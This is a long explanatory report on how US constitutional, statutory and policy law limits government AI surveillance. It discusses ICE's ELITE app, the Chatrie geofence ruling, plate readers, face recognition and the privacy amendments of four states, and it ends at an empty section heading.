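# Constitutional text as a limit on government AI surveillance

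## How governments use AI to watch people, and which laws apply

Government AI surveillance occurs when a public body collects, buys, links or analyses data about people and uses machine learning to identify them, track them or draw conclusions about them. In the United States it ranges from roadside cameras that read number plates for a town's police to federal systems that combine health, criminal and commercial records. The federal Constitution, state constitutions, statutes and agencies' own policies each cover only part of it, and they differ greatly in whom they bind and how easy they are to change. Since 2014, voters in four states have added protection for electronic data or personal information to their state constitutions, where a later legislature cannot repeal it by passing a statute.

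### From a record to an arrest

Surveillance of this kind has five stages: a public body collects data, buys more, links the data to particular people, identifies someone or infers something about them, and acts on the result. A current example of all five is ELITE, an app that the data-analysis company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people.

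Other agencies collect much of the data. According to internal ICE material reported in *‘ELITE’*, the January 2026 404 Media article that revealed the app, ELITE receives addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services. Fortune (2026) names Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as one of the databases. ICE also buys data. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, reported on procurement records in which the agency plans to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars more for continued access to data that it can feed into a Palantir platform. The public knows little about these purchases, and Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to make federal agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it.

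At the linking stage, commercial large language models extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the app's entry in the AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. An officer then sees a map of potential targets, a dossier on each of them and a "confidence score" for the person's current address, according to the manual in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

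Details of how officers use the map emerged in *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, an Oregon class action over warrantless immigration arrests, in which Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the arresting agents to testify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes his February 2026 opinion. The app plotted people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities and could include people who had since become citizens. Officers testified that the leads were generally not accurate. One team went to an apartment complex that a member had called "target rich", read out plate numbers at random for a colleague to run through a database, and followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without checking who was driving. An officer also photographed the lead plaintiff and ran the photo through Mobile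 Fortify, ICE's face-recognition app. The first search returned a possible match that the officer was unsure about, and the second returned a different person. ICE detained the plaintiff on October 30, 2025 and moved her to a detention facility in another state the same day.

DHS maintains that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and that officers check them before acting. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony, though the department may be describing only the language model and the officers the whole app. It is not public how much of the map and the score depends on machine learning. This makes it difficult to draft a rule about "AI", since an agency can truthfully say that the AI did only the clerical part.

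Clerical work has limited what governments can learn from their own files. If an officer needed ten minutes to find the address in an old rap sheet and type it into a database, a million rap sheets would take about 83 working years, so in practice most of the addresses would never be entered. A language model removes that obstacle, and the government can use files it has held for years to find out where people live. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, a piece for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, writes that government is "no longer limited by the number of people it employs". Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, raises the same concern about the Pentagon, which could use its access to commercial language models to surveil Americans.

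Epstein's phrase is too strong for the last stage, because somebody still has to make the arrest. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE added more than 12,000 employees at about the time that ELITE appeared. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. AI makes the middle of the process easier, when the government links data and draws inferences from it. A law that controls only how government gathers data, or only how it makes arrests, does not restrict those steps.

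### The Fourth Amendment

The first layer of law is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which dates from 1791 and protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects". It binds federal, state and local government. Other laws can add to this protection but cannot reduce it.

The Fourth Amendment applies only if the government has carried out a search or seizure, however intrusive its actions may otherwise feel. A search is an act that intrudes on a protected interest, and it must be reasonable. To conduct one, officers usually need a warrant, which is a judge's written permission given in advance. The judge may grant it only on probable cause, meaning sworn facts that make it fairly likely that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what officers may search and seize, a requirement called particularity.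 These rules assume that officers suspect someone before they search. A tool like ELITE instead starts with records on a great many people and uses them to find a reason for looking at one of them.

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about federal agents who listened in on a call from a public telephone booth, the Supreme Court held that a government act is a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must have expected privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. The test is flexible, but *A New State Constitutional Right to Information Privacy* (Scherr and Kurk, 2025) criticizes it because the outcome depends heavily on the individual judge's own sense of what is private. Scherr and Kurk are not neutral, since they drafted New Hampshire's privacy amendment, but the cases support their criticism. In *United States v. Jones* (2012),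 all nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search by putting a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, but they gave different reasons in three separate opinions.

The largest exception for data is the third-party doctrine, under which a person generally has no Fourth Amendment claim over information voluntarily given to someone else. The Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Both decisions came long before people began giving phone companies, email providers and apps a continuous record of their lives, and a strict reading of the doctrine would leave most of that record without Fourth Amendment protection.

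Two later decisions gave people more protection against searches. In *Riley v. California* (2014) the Court held unanimously that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, partly because of how much a phone holds and how far back its contents go. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining a phone company's records of one man's movements, 12,898 location points over 127 days, was a search. It kept the third-party doctrine but found these records too comprehensive for the doctrine to apply. The Court returned to phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. None of the three cases is about what government may do with data it already holds lawfully, which is where AI has made the most difference.

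### State constitutions

Each state has its own constitution, nearly always with its own search-and-seizure clause, and the state's courts have the final say on its meaning. Some courts follow a lockstep reading, giving the state clause the same meaning as the matching federal clause. Others read it independently, which may give people more protection. The standard example is household rubbish. The US Supreme Court held in *California v. Greenwood* (1988) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a rubbish bag left out for collection. According to Scherr and Kurk, the highest courts of New Hampshire, New Jersey, Iowa and Washington all found the opposite under their own constitutions. On a question closer to AI, Massachusetts's highest court required a warrant for extended tracking through phone location records in *Commonwealth v. Augustine* (2014), four years before the US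 Supreme Court decided *Carpenter*.

A state constitution binds the state and its towns and counties but not federal agencies, so no amendment to Oregon's constitution would have stopped ICE from using ELITE there. State constitutions are better suited to limiting state and local surveillance, such as police departments' use of cameras sold by the company Flock. Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance*, argues that a system sold for reading number plates can now track dissenters. Local data also reaches federal agencies, which Epstein notes often benefit when state and local police expand their surveillance.

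### Statutes and agency policy

The injunction in the Oregon case rested on statutes, which can be far more detailed than a constitution. The plaintiffs claimed violations of the Fourth Amendment, the immigration statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, the judge found them likely to succeed on the Administrative Procedure Act claim. The immigration statute allows an arrest without a warrant only if the person is likely to escape before officers can get one, and ICE had a practice of making such arrests without considering this. The injunction orders ICE to make that individual judgement before each arrest, but does not forbid the map.

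The government appealed in April. According to OPB's *'This is sloppy work'* (2026), the judge found in November 2026 that ICE had kept making warrantless arrests, significantly more than the 13 the government had acknowledged, and that one officer had lied in an official arrest report. A stronger source of law would still have depended on the same officers to follow it.

Other federal statutes regulate the linking stage directly, though their terms date from the mainframe era. The Privacy Act of 1974 regulates how federal agencies handle records about individuals. A later law on computer matching requires a formal agreement between agencies that run a "matching program", and it gives people notice and a chance to correct the data before an agency acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, found no public record of such an agreement for ELITE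 and no clear sign that anyone had received notice, but concluded that too little is public to say whether ELITE counts as a matching program. Loftus reports that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for the app. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Privacy Act needs wider coverage and an independent overseer.

States also legislate, and their statutes can regulate the companies that sell data, which limits on a state's own officers cannot do. Epstein's organisation backs a Massachusetts privacy bill partly to keep the federal government from getting such data.

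Agency policy is the weakest layer. A 2025 White House memorandum requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI and presumes that law-enforcement and biometric uses qualify, but agency officials may decide otherwise. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that DHS rated 51 active uses in its inventory as high-impact and exempted 46 others that the memorandum presumed to be high-impact. ELITE was among the 46 because, according to DHS, its output is not a "principal basis" for decisions about people. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues doubt that anyone could challenge that classification. Mobile Fortify was rated high-impact, but ICE was using it in the field before it had finished the impact assessment or set up a way for people to appeal a wrong match.

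### Entrenchment, and how states amend

Unlike the statutes and agency policies below it, a constitution is entrenched, which means an ordinary legislative majority cannot change it. An agency can rewrite its policy with a memorandum, and a legislature can repeal a statute by majority vote, usually with the executive's signature. To change the US Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress must normally propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must ratify it. The states have ratified 27 amendments, ten of them together in 1791 and the most recent in 1992.

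State constitutions are much easier to change. States have adopted more than 7,000 amendments to their current constitutions, an average of about 140 each, though the number varies widely from state to state. Usually the legislature proposes an amendment and the voters approve or reject it at an election; Delaware alone leaves the voters out. In about a third of the states citizens can also propose one by petition. The thresholds in the four states that have acted on data privacy show the range:

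| State | Vote needed in the legislature | Vote needed at the ballot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missouri | Majority of each house | Majority |
| New Hampshire | Three-fifths of each house | Two-thirds |
| Michigan | Two-thirds of each house | Majority |
| Montana | Two-thirds of all legislators, both houses together | Majority |

Easy amendment makes constitutional protection against surveillance a realistic goal for a state, at a time when a new federal amendment is hardly imaginable. But the same procedure can weaken or remove a clause, so the protection is easier to undo than the word "constitutional" suggests.

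The drafter must also decide whether the text should name a technology or its products, such as "electronic data", or only an interest or a kind of harm, such as privacy. Technology-specific text makes it clear to judges that what it names is covered, but it may miss whatever comes later. Technology-neutral text can cover later inventions if judges are willing to read it broadly. Of the four amendments, Missouri's (2014), Michigan's (2020) and Montana's (2022) add electronic data to an existing search-and-seizure clause. New Hampshire's (2018) creates a separate right covering private or personal information and names no technology. Anyone considering a fifth would need to know whether constitutional text that names a technology constrains government better than statutes do.

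## What the Fourth Amendment covers after Chatrie, and what it leaves open

A new clause is worth drafting only if existing law leaves something unprotected. The U.S. Supreme Court expanded Fourth Amendment protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that police carry out a search when they get a person's phone location records from a company, even if the records cover only two hours. But the case concerned only one of the ways governments get data.

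### The robbery and the request to Google

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and took $195,000. The police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a mobile phone. They learned nothing more, and in June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone inside a boundary on a map at a given time. Police use these warrants when they have a crime scene but no suspect.

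The company was Google, whose Location History feature logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had turned the feature on. The police drew a circle of 150-metre radius around the credit union, and Google released the data in three steps. It first supplied anonymised records for the 19 users inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including outside the circle. The officers then picked three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

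Chatrie asked the trial judge to exclude the evidence. The judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted it under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers found while reasonably relying on a warrant. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, held that no search had taken place. The full court then split seven to seven on that question and affirmed the trial judge's decision in one sentence.

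### Why two hours of data were enough

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court. The government mainly argued that two hours of data is too little to count as a search. *Carpenter* had settled only that obtaining seven days or more of phone-company records is a search, so the government proposed a grace period of some hours.

Kagan answered that a few hours can show that someone visited a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally. She added that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much officers find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the agents in *Katz* recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. Finally, a short time window does little to limit officers who can look back through a record of everything and choose any hours they like. This last point matters most for AI surveillance, because officials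 can also search large plate-reader databases and linked agency files after the event.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that police had not conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to help them follow a car. Kagan gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not apply. The beeper was rudimentary, and the car was on public roads in plain view, whereas a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices.

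The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, since Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan noted that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and had told Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how often Google would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email and storing photos, involves opting in to a service and leaving data with a company, and in her view people do not give up Fourth Amendment protection by doing these things. The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, so the doctrine still covers bank records and dialled numbers.

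Only five justices signed this reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote, but he would abandon the *Katz* test and ask whether the government had searched a person's own "papers" or "effects". He concluded that it had, reasoning that the records were much like Chatrie's property because he could edit or delete them and Google had promised to guard them against unauthorised access.

### The dissent and the questions sent back

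Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the Court should not have taken the case because Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway under the good-faith exception, and because Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and can no longer answer geofence warrants. On the merits, Alito argued that *Carpenter* depended on long tracking, a record that followed people everywhere, and data that phone users could not avoid creating. Chatrie's data covered two hours, centred on a public place, and came from an optional feature. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who accepts *Carpenter*, agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he voluntarily disclosed to Google.

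Alito's most useful argument for a drafter is that the majority opinion doesn't tell judges which other records need a warrant, even though card payments, online purchases and search histories can reveal as much as location does. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina blog *NC Criminal Law*, takes a more hopeful view of the same uncertainty and suggests that the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. Both views are predictions about later cases.

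The Court also declined to decide whether the search was reasonable. It sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to consider whether each of the three steps had probable cause and met the particularity requirement. Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, the open-ended kind the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish, and objects that the later steps let officers choose whom to look at more closely. The warrant told them only to "attempt to narrow down the list". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. She noted that the officers first asked for additional data and account details on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted.

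### Test case 1: location data demanded from a company

Five uses of surveillance cover most of what a drafter must consider, and any proposed wording can be tested against each. The simplest is the one in *Chatrie*, where police demand that a company disclose the location of everyone near a crime scene. This is now a search and normally needs a warrant, though the Court kept the usual exception for emergencies.

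Google's change has not ended geofence warrants. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received them, though Google was the only company known to respond. NC Criminal Law cites the example of the Starbucks app, whose privacy notice lets the company collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

It is unclear whether any warrant for such data can be valid. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are general warrants and therefore always invalid. Other courts had been more permissive. The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court set aside decisions from two of them, Texas's highest criminal court and the Eleventh Circuit, and sent the cases back for reconsideration, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

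Machine learning makes Jackson's objection harder to answer. If a model ranked the 19 phones by how suspicious their movements looked, the officers would have a method for narrowing the list, but a magistrate could not review that method unless someone explained in the application how the ranking worked.

### Test case 2: the same data bought from a broker

Police can often buy location data that they would otherwise have to demand. Many phone apps pass this data to advertising companies and data brokers, which sell it. It usually comes with an advertising identifier instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another is easy to link to a person. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Fog Data Science was selling local police a tool for searching such data. An officer could draw a shape on a map and see which devices had been inside it, as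 with a geofence warrant.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on government purchases of commercially available data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such data. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, reached a similar conclusion in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021). He reasoned that a company that holds records in its own right can choose to share them, including by selling them.

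*Chatrie* did not settle whether the Fourth Amendment covers data the government buys, and lawyers on both sides will quote it. Kagan wrote in her introduction that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand" the information, which suggests compulsion. Later she wrote of police who "acquire" or "access" it, which also describes buying it. She also rejected the idea that companies can freely pass on to the government whatever people share by using their phones, and a sale looks much like that. Under Gorsuch's approach, the question would be whether a broker can sell something that still belongs to the phone's owner.

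It would be odd if police needed a warrant to order two hours of data from Google but could buy two years of it without one, but odd results can last a long time in Fourth Amendment law. For now, agencies act as if they don't need a warrant to buy data, except where a statute forbids the purchase, as Montana's has since 2025.

### Test case 3: plate records searched across many towns

Flock and its competitors use roadside cameras and machine vision to photograph passing vehicles and read their plates. Their systems store each plate with a time and place, commonly for about a month. An officer can then search for all the sightings of one car, including those from other towns' cameras. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in May 2025 Texas officials searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had self-administered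 an abortion. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and his officers wanted to get her to a hospital.

Two federal trial judges have reached opposite conclusions about plate searches since *Chatrie*. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma suppressed evidence from a warrantless search in which a deputy looked up a passing car, apparently only because it had a California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings in several states from one month of data, which Hill called "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In late November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and admitted plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. He relied on the *Knotts* rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. He described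 the database as a set of snapshots and would not speculate about what Flock might be able to do in future.

Two drivers challenged the whole camera programme in Norfolk, Virginia. On January 27, 2026, before *Chatrie*, a federal trial judge ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, holding that the programme did not amount to a search. Parsi argues that the judge was wrong in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, a critique for the advocacy group Secure Justice. The drivers have some support from a precedent of the Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Norfolk. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), it held by eight votes to seven that police conducted a search when they used aerial photographs of most of Baltimore to trace people's movements, even though each person was only a dot.

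Commentators disagree about which way the law is moving. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent federal and state cases as a sign that plate readers are unconstitutional. *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (Reason, 2026) rated the challengers' chances as poor. Flock says Hill's ruling goes against the great weight of authority and will not survive an appeal. The Alabama decision came two weeks after Tokson's article and suggests its title was premature.

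*Chatrie* helps both sides. Hill's position fits Kagan's point that officers who can query a store of past movements have a power that no time limit really restrains. Lewis's position fits Kagan's reason for distinguishing *Knotts*, because plate readers record only public roads. A court could compromise by counting cameras, as Massachusetts's highest court did in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). It found no search where police had cameras on just two bridges but thought a dense enough network would be different. A court taking this approach would have to decide how many cameras are too many, the sort of line Kagan refused to draw for hours of phone data.

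Plate readers have also met political resistance. Falayi (2026), in *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back*, found opposition from Norfolk to the small town of Elkton. Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have cancelled or declined to renew their contracts. Ending a contract protects residents from their own police's plate readers only while the council keeps to its decision, and it doesn't remove the cameras in the next town.

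### Test case 4: face recognition on live public cameras

A live system finds each face in a video feed, converts it into a string of numbers and compares that string with those of people on a watchlist. If two strings are similar enough, it sends an alert. Mobile Fortify checks one person an officer chooses to photograph, but a live system checks everyone who walks past the camera.

In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had received automatic alerts for about two years from a privately run network of more than 200 cameras, even though a city ordinance allowed face recognition only in searches for specific suspects in violent crimes.

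The Supreme Court has not decided whether live face recognition is a search, and its older decisions favour the government. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice recordings, the Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world. In *Carpenter*, it expressly declined to question conventional tools such as security cameras. By that reasoning, police who get a match from one camera learn only what an officer with a good memory could have seen from the pavement.

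A network that keeps every match is much closer to Location History, since police could reconstruct where a person had been without having suspected anyone beforehand. The Baltimore decision would help a challenger, and so would Kagan's remark about surveillance of any number of people in any number of places, but she was describing a phone that its owner carries indoors. As in the plate-reader cases, a challenger would have to persuade a court that the scale of the tracking matters more than its public setting. Even that argument would probably fail against a system that sends alerts and deletes everything else.

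### Test case 5: a model that links records the government already holds

ELITE works this way when it draws addresses from Medicaid records and rap sheets. Nobody demands, buys or photographs anything new. The Privacy Act and the computer-matching rules may apply, but they have the weaknesses already described. Legal scholars disagree about whether analysis by itself can be a search under the Fourth Amendment.

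Kerr gives the conventional answer in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts have traditionally asked whether each step of an investigation, taken separately, was a search. If none was, combining the results does not create one. A detective who reads two files and notices that they mention the same car has not conducted a search, even if the connection is revealing. Kerr thinks courts should keep this approach, partly because they would otherwise have to decide how much combining is too much. He also supported the government in *Chatrie*, filing the *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) as an outside adviser to the Court.

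Alito's dissent added another argument for the same side. He wrote that Google gave the police only a spreadsheet of facts drawn from its Location History files, not the files themselves, and that nobody owns the facts of their own movements. He compared this to a proofreader who reads a man's private memoir of his crimes and then tells the police where the man was on the day of the crime. By that reasoning, an AI model's summary of agency files would intrude on nobody's property. No other justice joined that part of the dissent.

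Emily Berman takes the opposite view in *When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2017), arguing that some queries of information the government has lawfully collected should count as searches in their own right. The Court has distinguished possession from examination before. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), it treated the chemical analysis of railway workers' drug test samples as a further invasion of privacy after their collection. In *Riley*, the police lawfully held the phone but still needed a warrant to look through it.

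The closest decision comes from foreign-intelligence surveillance. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that when the government queries a database of communications it collected without individual warrants, the query must satisfy the Fourth Amendment separately from the collection. On remand, the trial judge found that agents' warrantless queries had been unconstitutional but declined to suppress the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

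Gorsuch's concurrence in *Chatrie* offers a useful definition for arguing that AI analysis of records is a search. He adopts an old dictionary's definition of a search as looking over or through something in order to find something, and a model that reads a million rap sheets for addresses does that. But he would also require that the thing searched be the person's own paper or effect, and a police department's rap sheet hardly qualifies. The definition helps much more when agencies hold copies of someone's emails or phone contents.

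The disagreement is over whether a person keeps any privacy interest in a record after the government has lawfully obtained it. If not, later analysis cannot intrude on that interest. Berman's side has the stronger argument when a model produces a fact that was in none of the records, such as a pregnancy inferred from prescriptions and travel. Its argument is weaker when the model only finds an address that was already in a file, which is most of what DHS says ELITE's model does.

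Current law favors Kerr's side. *Chatrie* did not change this, since Kagan placed the search at the point when police acquire the data. She also repeated an old rule that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts, regardless of what police find. A challenger could reply that each query starts a new search, as the Second Circuit in effect held. But that case concerned the contents of private messages, and a court could easily limit the holding to such messages.

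### Are the courts making new text redundant?

A sceptic might ask, given all this, why anyone should amend a constitution. The Fourth Amendment mentions no technology later than paper, yet the Court has applied it to phone booths, thermal imagers, GPS trackers and smartphones. Kagan ended her opinion by saying that Google's database is new but the principle covering it is not. In *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, Crocker and Lynch (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, interpret the decision to mean that even short-term surveillance of people's movements is a search. If lower courts accept that reading, a ballot measure adding electronic data to a state constitution would give residents protection they already have.

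The argument is much stronger for some uses than for others:

| Test case | Federal law in December 2026 | Is new text redundant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Location data demanded from a company | A search; police normally need a warrant | Largely, except on what the warrant must contain |
| 2. The same data bought from a broker | No Supreme Court ruling; agencies buy without warrants | No |
| 3. Plate records searched across towns | Trial judges disagree | Too early to say |
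| 4. Live face recognition | No Supreme Court ruling; older cases favour the government | No, and least of all for systems that keep no record |
| 5. Linking records already held | Usually not a search | No |

Over the next ten years, the courts may deal with some of the other four practices in the table as well. This is quite possible for plate readers, because criminal defendants constantly raise the issue and appeals courts will have to resolve it. Live face recognition might follow if the plate-reader cases go against the police. Data purchases are harder to challenge, since a defendant may never learn that the police bought the data. Linking is harder still, because the Court would have to accept that analysis can be a search, and every decision from *Katz* to *Chatrie* dealt with how the government got the information.

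Courts are also slow. The police searched Google's location records in June 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, eleven months after Google stopped storing such records. For those seven years officers had no binding answer from the Court, and Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020 alone. Chatrie will probably get nothing from the ruling, because the officers in his case relied on a warrant in good faith. New constitutional text could have made it clear to officers and judges in 2019 that location records were protected. It would not necessarily have produced a quicker ruling, since someone would still have had to sue and a court would have had to interpret the text.

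The protection depends on five justices who share Kagan's reasoning and a sixth who would prefer to reach the same result through property law. A later Court could limit the ruling to phones, or to cases where the government compels a company to hand over data. A state that wrote the same rule into its own constitution would still have it then, unless its courts interpreted the clause to match federal law.

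## What four states added to their constitutions

Missouri, Michigan and Montana amended their search clauses, while New Hampshire added a one-sentence, stand-alone privacy right. A drafter could copy either design, but none of the four states wrote a rule as precise as the one in *Chatrie*.

### The words

Like the Fourth Amendment, each of the three search clauses has two parts. The first lists what people may keep secure from unreasonable searches and seizures, and the second sets the conditions for a warrant. All three states added words to both parts.

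| State | Where the words went | Added protection | Added to the warrant conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missouri (2014) | Article I, section 15 | "and electronic communications and data" | "or access electronic data or communication"; "or the data or communication to be accessed" |
| Michigan (2020) | Article I, section 11 | "electronic data, and electronic communications" | "or to access electronic data or electronic communications" |
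| Montana (2022) | Article II, section 11 | "electronic data and communications" | "or to access electronic data or communications" |
| New Hampshire (2018) | New article 2-b | A right to "live free from governmental intrusion in private or personal information" | Nothing |

Missouri's drafters took the most care over warrants. Under the text in Justia's *Missouri Constitution*, a warrant for data must describe it "as nearly as may be". Michigan got much the same result with fewer words because its old clause already forbade warrants that did not describe "them", meaning whatever the warrant covered. Montana's drafters added data to what a warrant can cover but not to what it must describe. The text in the Montana Legislature's *Section 11. Searches and seizures* (2023) still requires a warrant to describe only the place to be searched or "the person or thing to be seized". A Montana judge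 could treat data as a thing, but the Supreme Court remanded the particularity question in *Chatrie*, and a challenger would have an easier time with Missouri's wording.

Michigan's 2020 amendment left in place a sentence in the section that lets prosecutors use drugs, guns and explosives as evidence if officers seized them away from the grounds of a home. Courts held that sentence contrary to the Fourth Amendment about fifty years before the 2020 vote, according to a note in the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*.

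New Hampshire's article 2-b describes the right it protects as "natural, essential, and inherent", a phrase borrowed from article 2, the state's general declaration of natural rights. Article 2-b does not mention warrants, reasonableness or exceptions, so judges have to supply those rules.

### Sponsors, votes and ballot wording

Legislators proposed all four amendments. Republicans were the lead sponsors, though Neal Kurk had a Democratic co-sponsor in New Hampshire. Kurk later wrote about the amendment with Scherr.

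| State | Sponsors | Senate | House | Popular vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missouri, Amendment 9 | Rob Schaaf and Bob Dixon (R) | 31–1 | 114–28 | 729,750 to 246,515 (74.7% yes) |
| New Hampshire, Question 2 | Neal Kurk (R) and Robert Cushing (D) | 15–9 | 235–96 | 409,325 to 96,019 (81.0% yes) |
| Michigan, Proposal 2 | Jim Runestad (R) | 38–0 | 106–0 | 4,472,671 to 567,130 (88.7% yes) |
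| Montana, C-48 | Kenneth Bogner (R) | 50–0 | 76–23 | 365,091 to 78,334 (82.3% yes) |

Published vote counts for Missouri differ slightly. The official count is in the Missouri Secretary of State's *Official Results* (2014). *Missouri Electronic Data Protection, Amendment 9 (August 2014)*, from the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, lists two more yes votes, and an early tally on the website Voice of Missouri Business lists about 1,200 fewer. The other states' counts have no such discrepancy. New Hampshire's and Montana's are in the New Hampshire Secretary of State's *Constitutional Amendment Questions* (2018) and the Montana Secretary of State's *2022 Statewide General Election Canvass* (2022). Michigan's are in GameTimePA's *2020 Michigan Proposal 2* (2020), last updated on the day the state certified its results.

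New Hampshire's amendment was the hardest to pass. Question 2 needed three-fifths of the 24-member state Senate, or 15 votes, and got exactly 15. In the other three states combined, only one senator voted no. Question 2 then easily won the two-thirds it needed at the ballot, even though New Hampshire voters had rejected six of the nine amendments that legislators sent them between 1996 and 2016, according to Ballotpedia's *New Hampshire Question 2*.

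Hardly anyone campaigned for or against these amendments. Shortly before the vote, the three committees registered in support of Missouri's amendment had raised less than $12,000 in total, and one of them was also campaigning on other measures. Nobody registered any spending in New Hampshire or Montana. On election night, *Montana’s statewide results trickle as digital privacy amendment seems certain* (News From The States) described C-48 as "little covered". The majorities were large, but most voters probably heard very little argument on either side, and many may have known only the wording on the ballot.

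The ballot wording varied a good deal. Missouri asked voters whether people should be secure in their electronic communications and data "as they are now likewise secure in their persons, homes, papers and effects", a question legislators wrote into the Missouri Senate's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 27* (2014). The official explanation in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2014 Ballot Measures* (2014) said these would have "the same protections". Montana's ballot described an amendment "to explicitly include electronic data and communications in search and seizure protections", according to the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Constitutional Amendment No. 48 (C-48)*. New Hampshire printed the new article and asked voters whether they favoured it.

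Michigan's ballot summary made the broadest promise, telling voters that the government would need a warrant to "access a person's electronic data" or communications. Runestad told Michigan Public, a public radio network, that "It's going to require a warrant in every case." But the constitutional text only forbids unreasonable searches and sets conditions for warrants, and courts have long allowed some searches without one. Before the vote, *Accessing Electronic Data or Communications* (2020), by the legislature's nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency, listed consent, objects in plain view, stop and frisk, vehicles and emergencies as exceptions that could limit the amendment.

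A defence lawyer could cite Michigan's ballot summary as evidence of what voters thought they were approving. A Missouri prosecutor could cite that state's ballot question to argue that voters wanted data to have the same protection as paper and no more. The ballot summary therefore deserves nearly as much care as the amendment.

### What supporters expected

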